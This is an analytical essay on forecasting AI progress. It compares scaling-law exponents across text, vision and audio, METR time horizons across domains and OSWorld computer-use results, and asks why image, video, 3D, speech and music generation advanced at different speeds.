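For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. They compared the results with earlier ones for language, including GPT-3's. The networks predicted pictures of 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side one colour value at a time. The team first compressed 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and each frame of the 16-frame videos, into tokens. The image, video and mathematics networks were nearly identical apart from the length of their input. The team fitted loss directly against computation, which gives $\gamma$ without the derivation above.

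In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks at Meta in seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of characters. For each kind, they trained on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens and fitted the full formula.

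*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 experiments on text, vision and audio, alone and mixed, using networks of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The networks were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The paper extends the formula above to allow for repeated data and for competition between modalities inside one network. With a single modality and no repeated data, the extended formula reduces to the earlier one.

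### A common curve and a less common split

Henighan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law plus a constant in every modality they tested. This helps forecasters because it suggests that loss in a new modality will also fall smoothly as computation grows, with each tenfold increase reducing it by less than the last.

The best network size also grew as a power of computation, with nearly the same exponent in every domain. The exponent was 0.73 for language, 0.71 for video, 0.69 for mathematics and 0.64 to 0.75 for the various image formats. The researchers had not expected it to depend so little on the type of data.

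Part of this agreement may come from a shared error. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2020 experiments used losses from partway through long training runs to estimate the results of shorter runs, which exaggerates the benefit of larger networks. For text, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* corrected this and obtained an exponent of about 0.46.

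Later results agree less. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) trained networks on text and images together and found that the best amount of data grew as $C^{0.53}$ for language and $C^{0.63}$ for vision. Using a mixture of experts halved the difference between the exponents. Khandelwal and colleagues put the exponent for network size at 0.50 for text and vision and 0.62 for audio. They cite an earlier audio study that found only 0.37, and suggest that their different architecture and cleaner recordings explain the gap. Estimates also depend on the statistical method. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), two ways of analysing the same training runs gave exponents of about 0.65 and 0.58 for text.

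### What ten times the computation buys

With the 2026 exponents, reducible loss falls at a different rate in each modality as computation increases. For text, $\gamma$ is $0.34 \times 0.34 / 0.68 = 0.17$, so ten times the computation leaves $10^{-0.17}$, or 68%, of the reducible loss.

| | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Reducible loss left after 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve it |
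|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 68% | 59 times |
| Vision | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 56% | 16 times |
| Audio | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 63% | 33 times |

Audio gains as much from extra data as vision does, but much less from extra parameters, and the smaller exponent holds back the whole.

The vision row measures both describing pictures and generating them. Half of the vision data consisted of pictures followed by captions, and half of captions followed by pictures. The test data came from the same mix, and the vision loss includes the text tokens. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted parts of the formula to each task, they found that text in the training mix made captions easier to predict and image tokens harder. They did not estimate separate exponents, so the 56% doesn't establish that image generation alone improves faster than text. The audio loss also includes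 text tokens, and the recordings are of speech, so the audio row provides no estimate for music.

The formula's $N$ also counts the parameters of experts that are idle for a given token. The active share of parameters fell from about 57% in the smallest network to about 31% in the largest, so computation grew more slowly than $N \times D$.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that developers can find fresh data. Ten times the computation on vision calls for about 3.2 times as many training tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that repeating vision data, however often, is worth at most about as much as one pass over the same amount of new data. For audio, the limit is about 1.8 passes. They note that mixtures of experts may tolerate repetition worse than other networks. If a developer starts from the best split between network size and data, has no new vision data and spends the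 whole tenfold increase on a larger network, only the size term shrinks, and about 65% of the reducible loss remains instead of 56%. No amount of further computation spent this way could bring it below about half. If 3D shapes follow a similar law, the shortage of well-built examples would slow progress in the same way, even with exponents as favourable as those for vision.

### The ranking changes from study to study

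The same calculation gives very different results for the older experiments. Each figure in the table is the share of the reducible loss that remains after a tenfold increase in computation, except the 2020 figure for text, which is a share of the total loss. The language data showed no sign of levelling off, so they provided no basis for estimating $E$.

| | Text | Images or vision | Speech or audio | Video |
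|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | 90% | 65% (8 × 8 pixels), 79% (32 × 32) | | 72% |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2023 | 80% | 86%, or 88% with captions | 73% | |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026 | 68% | 56% | 63% | |

Images were among the slowest categories to improve with added computation in the 2023 study, where halving their reducible loss would have taken about 43,000 times as much. In the 2026 study, vision improved fastest. The 2026 vision loss included captions, but that alone doesn't explain the reversal, because images with captions were the slowest category of all in 2023. The two studies also used different image tokens, data and network designs, and their results don't show which of these differences mattered most.

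The share of reducible loss that remains after a tenfold increase in computation varies even within one modality. For text, the table gives 80% and 68%, the exponents from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* imply 70%, and the text curve in *More Than Seeing* implies 63%. That range is wider than the gap between text and vision in 2026. For images, the share varies with resolution even within one set of experiments, so a forecaster would have to specify the resolution. When Henighan and colleagues shrank the same photographs to 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, the shares were 65%, 69% and 79%.

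One cause of this instability is that nobody can observe $E$. A higher estimate of $E$ makes the remaining reducible loss smaller, so the same absolute improvement becomes a larger percentage of it. Khandelwal and colleagues show how much this matters by refitting their formula to fewer network sizes:

| Sizes used in the fit | Text | Vision | Audio | Estimated $E$ for audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
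| Two smallest | 66% | 59% | 30% | 5.06 |
| All but the largest | 68% | 52% | 67% | 4.26 |
| All six | 68% | 56% | 63% | 4.37 |

Across five sizes, audio and text improve at practically the same rate, although the two smallest sizes alone would have shown audio improving much faster than text or vision. Vision's lead over text is more reliable because it appears in every refit, but it was measured with only one set of tokens and one mixed loss.

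The formula predicts total loss much better than it identifies the exponents. Fitted to the five smaller sizes, it predicted every loss at the largest size to within 2.5%. But most of the total loss is irreducible, so a small percentage error in the total is a larger one in the reducible part. On a larger test run, the team predicted a text loss of 2.49 and the actual value was 2.43, an error of 2.5% of the total and about 12% of the reducible part. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows, which limits long-range forecasts based on it.

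### Lower loss is not the same as better output

Suppose the exponents were exactly right. They would still not tell a forecaster when people will find generated pictures or voices convincing.

Loss per token does not mean the same thing in different modalities, and even among images, comparisons depend on the unit. Henighan and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 3.13 nats per token for 8×8-pixel images and 2.21 for 32×32 ones. Per image, however, the larger ones have about eleven times the loss, at 6,806 nats compared with 602.

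Percentages remove the unit but bring in another choice, between reducible and total loss. The larger test run mentioned above had losses of 2.43 for text, 6.42 for vision and 5.26 for audio. If its reducible loss shrank by the percentages in the 2026 table, the total loss would fall by about 7% for text, 6% for audio and 5% for vision. The order is the reverse of the one for reducible loss. (This run was mostly text and far from the best split for vision or audio, so the figures only illustrate the problem.)

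Differences between tokenisers, the programs that turn data into tokens, also make scaling results harder to compare. Aghajanyan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 image tokens, while Khandelwal and colleagues used about 131,000. If a tokeniser discards the fine texture of skin, a network can predict its tokens perfectly and the decoded face will still look like plastic. A tokeniser that preserves the texture may produce tokens that are harder to predict, so the loss could rise while the pictures improve. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that other tokenisers could shift their exponents, although they expect qualitative comparisons to hold.

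Loss also gives no special weight to the mistakes people notice. A sixth finger and a slightly wrong shade of grey in the background each affect few tokens, but people are more likely to notice the finger. To test how far loss and usefulness diverge, Yan and colleagues trained transformers to generate pictures of 32 by 32 pixels one pixel at a time. They measured the loss, how well the networks' internal features supported the classification of photographs, and how closely the networks' completions of half-hidden pictures matched real ones. They scored the completions using a Fréchet distance similar to FID but with features from a newer network. For the best completions, the amount of data had to grow three to five times as fast as for the best classification. The best completions also required more data per parameter than the lowest loss did, so a developer who minimised loss would not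 have trained the best network for making pictures.

A measure of quality can still follow its own scaling law within a modality. When the team fitted a curve to the Fréchet distance itself, they predicted 244 for a run with five times the computation, and the result was 240. But a better Fréchet distance doesn't always mean that people prefer the images. The best ImageNet generators score better than real photographs, even though people prefer the photographs.

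Improvements in loss that look negligible can also matter a great deal for a model's usefulness. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify photographs, larger networks made fewer errors, even at sizes where the generation loss had almost stopped falling.

Scaling laws describe how fast loss falls as computation grows, but not how low it must fall before people find the output convincing. People may tolerate different amounts of error in different modalities, so one can become convincing long before another even if their exponents are equal. For example, speech and video might both have $\gamma = 0.2$, but listeners might stop noticing faults in speech when half of today's reducible loss remains, while viewers notice faults in video until only 5% remains. Speech would then need $2^{5}$, or 32, times the computation, and video would need $20^{5}$, or 3.2 million,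 times. These thresholds are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones in comparable units.

Scaling laws also describe one training method at a time. Yan and colleagues estimated that pixel-by-pixel prediction would need about $10^{24}$ operations to support 80% accuracy in classifying ImageNet photographs. Other methods had already reached comparable accuracy with 2 to 5 × $10^{20}$ operations, a few thousand times fewer. Changing the method can therefore help more than several tenfold increases in computation. All three studies of multiple modalities used autoregressive networks, whereas many leading image and video generators use diffusion, which is trained with a different loss.

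Finally, the horizontal axis of a scaling law is computation, not time, so two fields with identical laws can progress at different speeds. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading AI models grows by a factor of four to five each year, which means a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. A smaller field that only doubles its computation each year would need more than three years for the same increase.

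### Do modalities pull each other along?

Modalities could also progress at the same pace because developers train one network on all of them. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that small networks trained on two modalities often did worse than two separate networks, but that this disadvantage shrank with scale. They used their formula to predict that, for speech and text, joint training would start to do better than separate training at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They trained a 30-billion-parameter network on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate networks.

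The newer results are less encouraging, because modalities evidently don't benefit equally when a single network grows. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that if a modality supplies only 10% of the training tokens, the network performs as if it had 66% of its parameters when that modality is text, 47% when it is vision and 19% when it is audio. Their networks were smaller than the predicted crossover size for speech and text, so the two studies may not conflict.

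Loss may not track output quality here either. In the 2026 mixtures, training on text made image tokens harder to predict. But in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a network trained on text and images followed prompts for images better than one trained only to turn text into images. The setups differ too much to be sure why the results differ. One possible reason is that following a prompt depends heavily on understanding the words, while image-token loss mostly reflects visual detail.

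*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the more ambitious claim that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their internal descriptions of the world should become alike, whichever modality they learned from. Its argument is that pictures and text are different views of the same world. If this is right, much of what a language model learns about bicycles should be useful for drawing one, and models in a newer modality could start from what models in older ones had already learned.

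The original evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision network finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to its caption. The alignment score is the share of these pictures and captions that match. Stronger language models had higher scores.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. The score across modalities fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because matching the ten nearest neighbours is much harder among 15 million items than among 1,024. But two vision networks, or two language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. Rough agreement across modalities remained, since the score stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the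 collection instead of the nearest ten items.

In their example of a car, both networks pick other cars when few pictures are available. With millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

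The trend with stronger language models has weakened too. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them and found that recent ones no longer followed the earlier trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by two tests closer to plain text prediction. They kept the vision networks fixed, so the result doesn't rule out further alignment if language and vision models improve together. In smaller tests, stronger language models matched video only slightly better and audio no better, though short captions may partly explain the audio result.

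*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had already corrected the similarity scores for network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, the correction removed most of the evidence for overall convergence but left the agreement between close neighbours. They argue that this agreement is also coarse, because the test again used about a thousand examples, so ten neighbours make up 1% of the collection.

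Coarse agreement is still useful. It is consistent with the image-prompt results, where a language model could help a generator decide what belonged in the picture but did little for spatial arrangement. A model for a new modality might therefore inherit knowledge of which objects and events belong together fairly quickly, but still have to learn the motion of a hand or the timbre of a voice from its own data. Even full convergence would not guarantee that modalities progress at the same pace, because networks could need very different amounts of data and computation to reach the same description of the world.

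## Task length in nine domains: similar rates, different levels

Scaling laws relate a model's error to computation, so they don't show how quickly a field improves from year to year. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, compared progress in different domains over time in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng. The study measures how well AI systems solve tasks, such as fixing software or answering science questions, not how well they generate pictures or music. But it is the most direct test so far of whether a trend in one domain holds in others, because it measures nine domains in a common unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task, which Elo ratings for images and video lack.

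### Turning test scores into minutes

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this scale four months earlier. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt most of the software tasks under the same conditions as the model, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, since the model usually works several times faster than a person.

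To find the horizon, researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the horizon, and the constant $c$ corrects for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, $c$ is 0.25, so the horizon is the task length at which the model gets 62.5% of the answers right. It can solve half of the questions, and it guesses a quarter of the other half correctly.

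The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6 and no guessing, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If the slope is close to zero, length hardly affects success and the horizon has little meaning. Kwa and Cheng therefore excluded benchmarks on which length did not predict difficulty.

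For some benchmarks they had only a model's overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. In those cases they assumed a slope of about 0.6. OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use such as changing settings or editing a document, shows how this works. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people took a median of about 112 seconds per OSWorld task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems then scored a little over 40%. If every task took 112 seconds and the score was 42%, the formula would give a horizon of 77 seconds. (Real tasks vary in length, so this is only a rough estimate.)

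The assumed slope has little effect on the horizon when a score is close to 50%, but the effect grows as the score moves away from 50%. A score of 90% would put the horizon at 13 times the typical task length if the slope is 0.6, and at 160 times if it is 0.3.

### Similar rates, with one clear exception

| Domain | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
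| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | | About 20 months |

METR first found exponential growth in task length in software. The results for mathematics and science suggest that software wasn't unusual. Task lengths in computer use were far shorter but grew at a similar rate.

The rates are only loosely similar. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold. Someone who knew only that a new domain belonged to this group could predict rapid exponential growth, but could not predict the domain's horizon a year later to within a factor of ten.

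Driving improved much more slowly. A car's horizon is roughly the length of drive it completes half the time without the driver taking over. Doubling every 20 months, that horizon would grow 3.5-fold in three years, compared with 512-fold at software's four-month doubling time. A forecaster who had applied the software trend to Tesla's cars would have greatly overestimated their progress, although Tesla is only one company and its competitors may have progressed faster.

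### A fifty-fold gap as a delay

Time horizons that grow exponentially are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so here equal rates do imply a fixed lag. It is the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the doubling time:

$$\text{lag} = \log_2(\text{gap}) \times \text{doubling time}$$

A fifty-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months each, computer use would be 22.6 months behind, or nearly two years. The result depends more on the doubling time than on the size of the gap:

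| Gap | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 11 months | 21 months | 32 months |
| 50-fold | 11 months | 23 months | 34 months |
| 100-fold | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |

If its time horizon doubles every four months, computer use should reach 100 minutes, roughly the level of software in July 2025, around the middle of 2027. Kwa and Cheng did not publish this date as a forecast, but it follows from their figures, and we can use later results to check whether computer use is on course.

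### Computer use up to late 2026

Scores on the original OSWorld rose quickly. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, the highest of several leading models, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% on a revised version of the test. These scores are above the human score of 73%, but they are weak evidence of ability on longer work because the typical task takes a person only two minutes. They also reflect only the final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, and Claude Opus 5, one of the top performers, achieved 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

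*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced a much longer test, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by gathering receipts from email and a bank's website while new messages change what it should do. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, the best result in the paper.

Because Opus 4.8 has a score on both tests, it is possible to estimate its horizon without assuming a slope. The log-odds of success, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, are 1.61 on the short test and −1.35 on the long one, and the median task lengths are about 5.7 doublings apart. This gives

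$$\beta \approx \frac{1.61 + 1.35}{5.7} \approx 0.52, \qquad h \approx 16 \text{ minutes}$$

The slope is close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. The calculation treats every task as having the median length and assumes that the two tests differ only in length, although XLANG Lab deliberately made the new one harder in other ways too.

The best comparable result for late 2026 on a leaderboard kept by Steel is 32.0% of tasks completed in full, which Meta reported for its own model, Muse Spark 1.3. At the same slope, that result would correspond to a horizon of 35 minutes. The forecasts below start at 1 to 2.5 minutes in July 2025 (100 minutes divided by a gap of 40 to 100) and double every four months.

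| Date | Forecast horizon | Estimate from results |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 7 to 17 minutes | 16 minutes |
| November 2026 | 16 to 40 minutes | 35 minutes |

Computer use was therefore roughly on course after 16 months, towards the upper end of the range. Task lengths in software also kept growing. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. The gap between 16 hours and 16 minutes is 60-fold, so computer use had improved about as fast as software without catching up.

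This check is less convincing than it looks in the table. The August 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0 changed some tasks and their grading, so part of the rise from 20.6% to 32.0% may not be progress. Snorkel AI measured a similar 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, but it helped create the benchmark, so its result isn't fully independent confirmation. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, which would mean a horizon of about an hour, but it had modified the tasks and grading.

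The results by task length are also less favourable. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. If these tasks typically take 30 minutes, the same slope implies a horizon of about 6 minutes for both models, just below the forecast range for June.

Some short tasks are hard for agents because they require quick reactions. In one, an advertisement moves around a hotel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent chooses where to click from a screenshot and misses because the advertisement has since moved. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, 44% were hard for the agents and 11% were easy. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. The overall rate has matched the forecast so far, but human time is a poorer guide to which tasks an agent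 can do in computer use.

The software around a model can also change its horizon considerably. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided each job among a manager, an executor that starts afresh on every subtask, and an auditor that checks the result. This raised the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed on a small subset of OSWorld 2.0 from 20.0% to 34.3%. At a slope of 0.52, that makes the horizon 2.7 times as long, equivalent to between five and six months of progress at the four-month doubling time. A forecast should therefore specify whether it concerns a model with standard software or the best system anyone can build around it.

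The definition of success matters even more. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into an average of about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint, while many developers advertise the average share of checkpoints passed. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on the second measure. Treating this score as a success rate would give a horizon of about two hours instead of 16 minutes, a difference equal to a year of progress.

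The partial scores show an improvement that time horizons don't measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with about 40 minutes of simulated working time per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with about 75 minutes. An agent that finishes in about half the time is more useful, even if the longest task it can complete stays the same.

### Why video length is a poor yardstick

METR's study also covered video understanding, in which a model answers questions about a video. Video length was only a weak measure of difficulty on the benchmark Video-MME, where a model scored 81.7% on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

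The formula can make a small gain in score look like a large gain in ability. Video-MME offers four answers to each question, so the two scores become 75.6% and 56.5% after the correction for guessing. If the short clips last about one minute and the long ones about 45, the slope is only 0.16 per doubling. The 50% horizon would then be about 2.4 hours, longer than any video in the test. If a later model scored 75% on the long videos, a gain of less than eight points, its horizon would jump to almost 16 hours, more than six times as long.

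A likely reason is that the length of a video can differ from the time a person needs to answer a question about it. A person who is asked what colour coat a character wears in the last scene can skip to the end. Long videos make the relevant moment harder to find, but often don't make the question itself much harder. Measuring how long people take to answer might work better, though some questions would still be hard for reasons unrelated to time.

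The weak effect of length means that minutes of video don't measure models' improvement the way minutes of human work do for software. Models' scores on video could still rise, so the weak effect doesn't show that they had stopped improving. Progress may carry over to a new domain where the old measure doesn't work. Clip length would also be a poor measure for generated video, since a long clip is easy to make if little happens in it.

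### Which tasks METR could measure

Kwa and Cheng warned that the data for many of their benchmarks were weaker than METR's own software data, and that any single result was noisy. They were also limited to existing benchmarks, and benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can score and that current models pass only some of the time. Their sample is therefore likely to leave out domains where work is hard to score or where models still fail every task, and progress may be slowest there.

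METR's own software tasks have a similar bias. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Judging a film is much more like scoring work as a whole than like running a unit test.

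Human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project would probably be faster. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the fifty-fold gap for computer use may not be unusually large.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

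METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a curve $f$ that could bend but never fall, and fitted the same curve to every system:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

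Here $\alpha_j$ is the general ability of system $j$. The fitted curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend wasn't an accident of fitting by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them from the rest. The curve did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be certain.

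They also found that success depends more on the particular task than the phrase "half the time" suggests. When a system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Similarly, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore help less than the 50% figure implies. The hobbyist's video generators likewise tended to fail again on shots they had already failed.

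Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale, the result was nearly identical to METR's original chart. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate. But a claim that compares domains, such as that computer use was fifty times behind, needs a reliable conversion, because ability scores have an arbitrary zero and unit, like Elo ratings.

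It is also uncertain how well the time a task takes humans predicts AI success in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots.

The flat stretch matters for the computer-use forecast because the estimated horizon rose from about 2 minutes to 35 between mid-2025 and late 2026, almost exactly the range in which software horizons are easiest to raise. Nguyen and Fithian analysed only software tasks, so computer use may not have the same flat stretch. But success on OSWorld 2.0 does fall steeply as tasks get longer. The models that XLANG Lab plotted succeeded on 20% to 24% of tasks below 45 minutes and on none above 163 minutes. If short computer tasks are as alike in difficulty as short software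 tasks, agents needed less improvement to reach 35 minutes than four doublings suggest. The remaining one and a half doublings to 100 minutes would then take longer than six months, and the forecast of mid-2027 would be too early.

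## What made progress fast or slow

AI has improved about as quickly at computer use as at software, but much more slowly at self-driving. Image, video, 3D model, speech and music generation also progressed at different speeds, perhaps partly because they differed in their data, computing power, borrowed components and customers.

### Five modalities side by side

Training compute is the hardest of these to compare, because few developers publish it. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations and found no image generators. Stable Diffusion 3 took less than $10^{23}$. Movie Gen, a video generator from Meta, took slightly under $10^{25}$. Epoch AI guessed that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 took more, because people preferred their clips and their developers had more chips. That guess relies partly on the assumption that compute improves quality, so it can't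 be used as evidence for it. The guess is also very uncertain. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training compute for the December 2024 version of Sora between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations.

Epoch AI searched for audio generators and found none trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. This sets an upper limit for publicly disclosed models but doesn't show how much computing they used. For 3D, training LRM for three days on 128 A100 chips took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

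| | Usable training data | Training compute (operations) | Taken from another modality | Judging one output | Tolerance for error | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5.85 billion captioned pictures on one public list | Under $10^{23}$ (Stable Diffusion 3) | Text encoders, captions written by language models | About a second | High for thumbnails, low for advertisements | 4 billion images a week from OpenAI's users |
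| Video | Over 20 million hours of raw footage for one model | Just under $10^{25}$ (Movie Gen), perhaps more for Sora and Veo | Image generators | As long as the clip | Higher for drafts than for finished work | Kling earns $240 million a year |
| 3D | 10.2 million objects, few labelled as well built | About $4 \times 10^{21}$ (LRM, 2023) | Image generators and image features | Minutes, to rotate the object and inspect its mesh | High for background props, low for characters | Meshy claims $100 million a year |
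| Speech | A million hours in one public collection | No estimate, none found above $10^{25}$ | Methods from image generation | Seconds | Low, because listeners know speech well | Telephone systems since the 1990s |
| Music | 1.2 million songs for Jukebox, with rights in dispute since | No estimate, none found above $10^{25}$ | Audio codecs that also suit speech | Up to several minutes | Fairly high, because an odd voice can pass as style | Investors value Suno at $5.4 billion |

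### Every factor has a counterexample

Speech generation progressed quickly with little data. Tacotron 2 came close to the quality of a professional's recordings after training on a single speaker, because reading aloud in one voice is a narrow task.

Video models have plenty of footage to learn from, but they still often break physical laws. According to the survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026), Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on more than 20 million hours of raw footage so that they could simulate the physical world. Yet on VideoPhy-2, a test of whether clips obey physical laws, a Cosmos model succeeded only 24.1% of the time. The best model in the comparison, Alibaba's Wan 2.1, scored 32.6% overall and 21.9% on the hardest scenes. More footage is available, and Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that he found it hard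 to imagine running out of video. One likely difficulty is that footage shows events, such as a glass breaking, but not the forces that cause them.

Training data needs variety as well as volume. The film studio Lionsgate licensed its library to the video company Runway in late 2024 to build a custom model. Within a year the project was reportedly failing, according to Rowand and Vickery (2026) in *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*, a report for the investment firm Activant Capital. They say the library was too small to have the variety the model needed to produce anything new.

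Video is not ahead of images, even though Movie Gen took about a hundred times as much compute as Stable Diffusion 3. Video needs more compute because clips are much larger than pictures, so total compute is a poor guide to progress across modalities. Budgets also vary widely within video. ByteDance's *Seaweed-7B* (2025) took 665,000 hours on H100 chips, about 3% of the survey's figure for Cosmos, yet the survey considers it competitive in visual quality. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) cost about $200,000 to train. But some abilities may need a minimum amount of compute. Peebles said that object permanence began to appear in the first Sora only above a critical amount.

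Borrowing from another modality doesn't guarantee fast progress. Speech was the first of the five modalities to come close to human quality, and it did so without reusing a trained image model. Developers of 3D generators borrowed heavily from image models and still struggle with topology.

Judging that takes little compute has a more direct effect, because developers can use the judgments to train models. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model took 0.04 seconds to judge an image that took 1.75 seconds to generate. A developer can generate 16 images per prompt and keep the best, or use the judgments to train the generator by reinforcement learning, so that one image is usually enough. If the training takes 2,000 chip-hours, it uses less compute overall than generating 16 images per prompt after about 267,000 prompts.

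That option requires a reliable judge, which is harder to find for video. In *ContentV*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) first used an automatic judge of whole clips, but the clips looked no better as their scores rose during training. They then decoded only the first frame of each clip and scored it with a judge built for images, which clearly improved visual quality. Easy judging can't be the whole explanation for fast progress, though. Pictures are the easiest outputs to check, but image generators took three years to master Scott Alexander's five prompts. Songs now often pass as human, even though each takes minutes to hear.

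Customers' tolerance for errors affects when a product becomes useful more than how fast it improves. Rowand and Vickery argue that companies accept flawed video drafts because their staff can fix them, while consumers compare every clip with professional work. Li and Moore make a similar distinction for images, between product thumbnails and an advertising campaign's main picture. But speech became convincing first, even though listeners notice small faults in it.

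Speech also shows that demand alone doesn't make progress fast. Companies had long paid for synthetic voices, but progress sped up only when neural networks offered a better method.

With six factors and only five modalities, almost any ranking can be explained after the fact. More plausibly, each modality progressed as fast as its scarcest input allowed. Speech had customers and recordings but lacked a method, 3D has methods but lacks well-built examples, and long video has footage but needs expensive computation. This explanation is flexible too, so it helps forecasters only if they name the scarce input in advance.

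### Shared methods and reused models

One of the two ways progress spreads between modalities is through shared methods, such as diffusion, the transformer or training on people's preferences. For example, Peebles says that most of Sora's competitors have also adopted the diffusion transformer, which he helped develop for images. A shared method can start rapid progress in several modalities within a few years, but the models for each modality still have to be trained on its own data.

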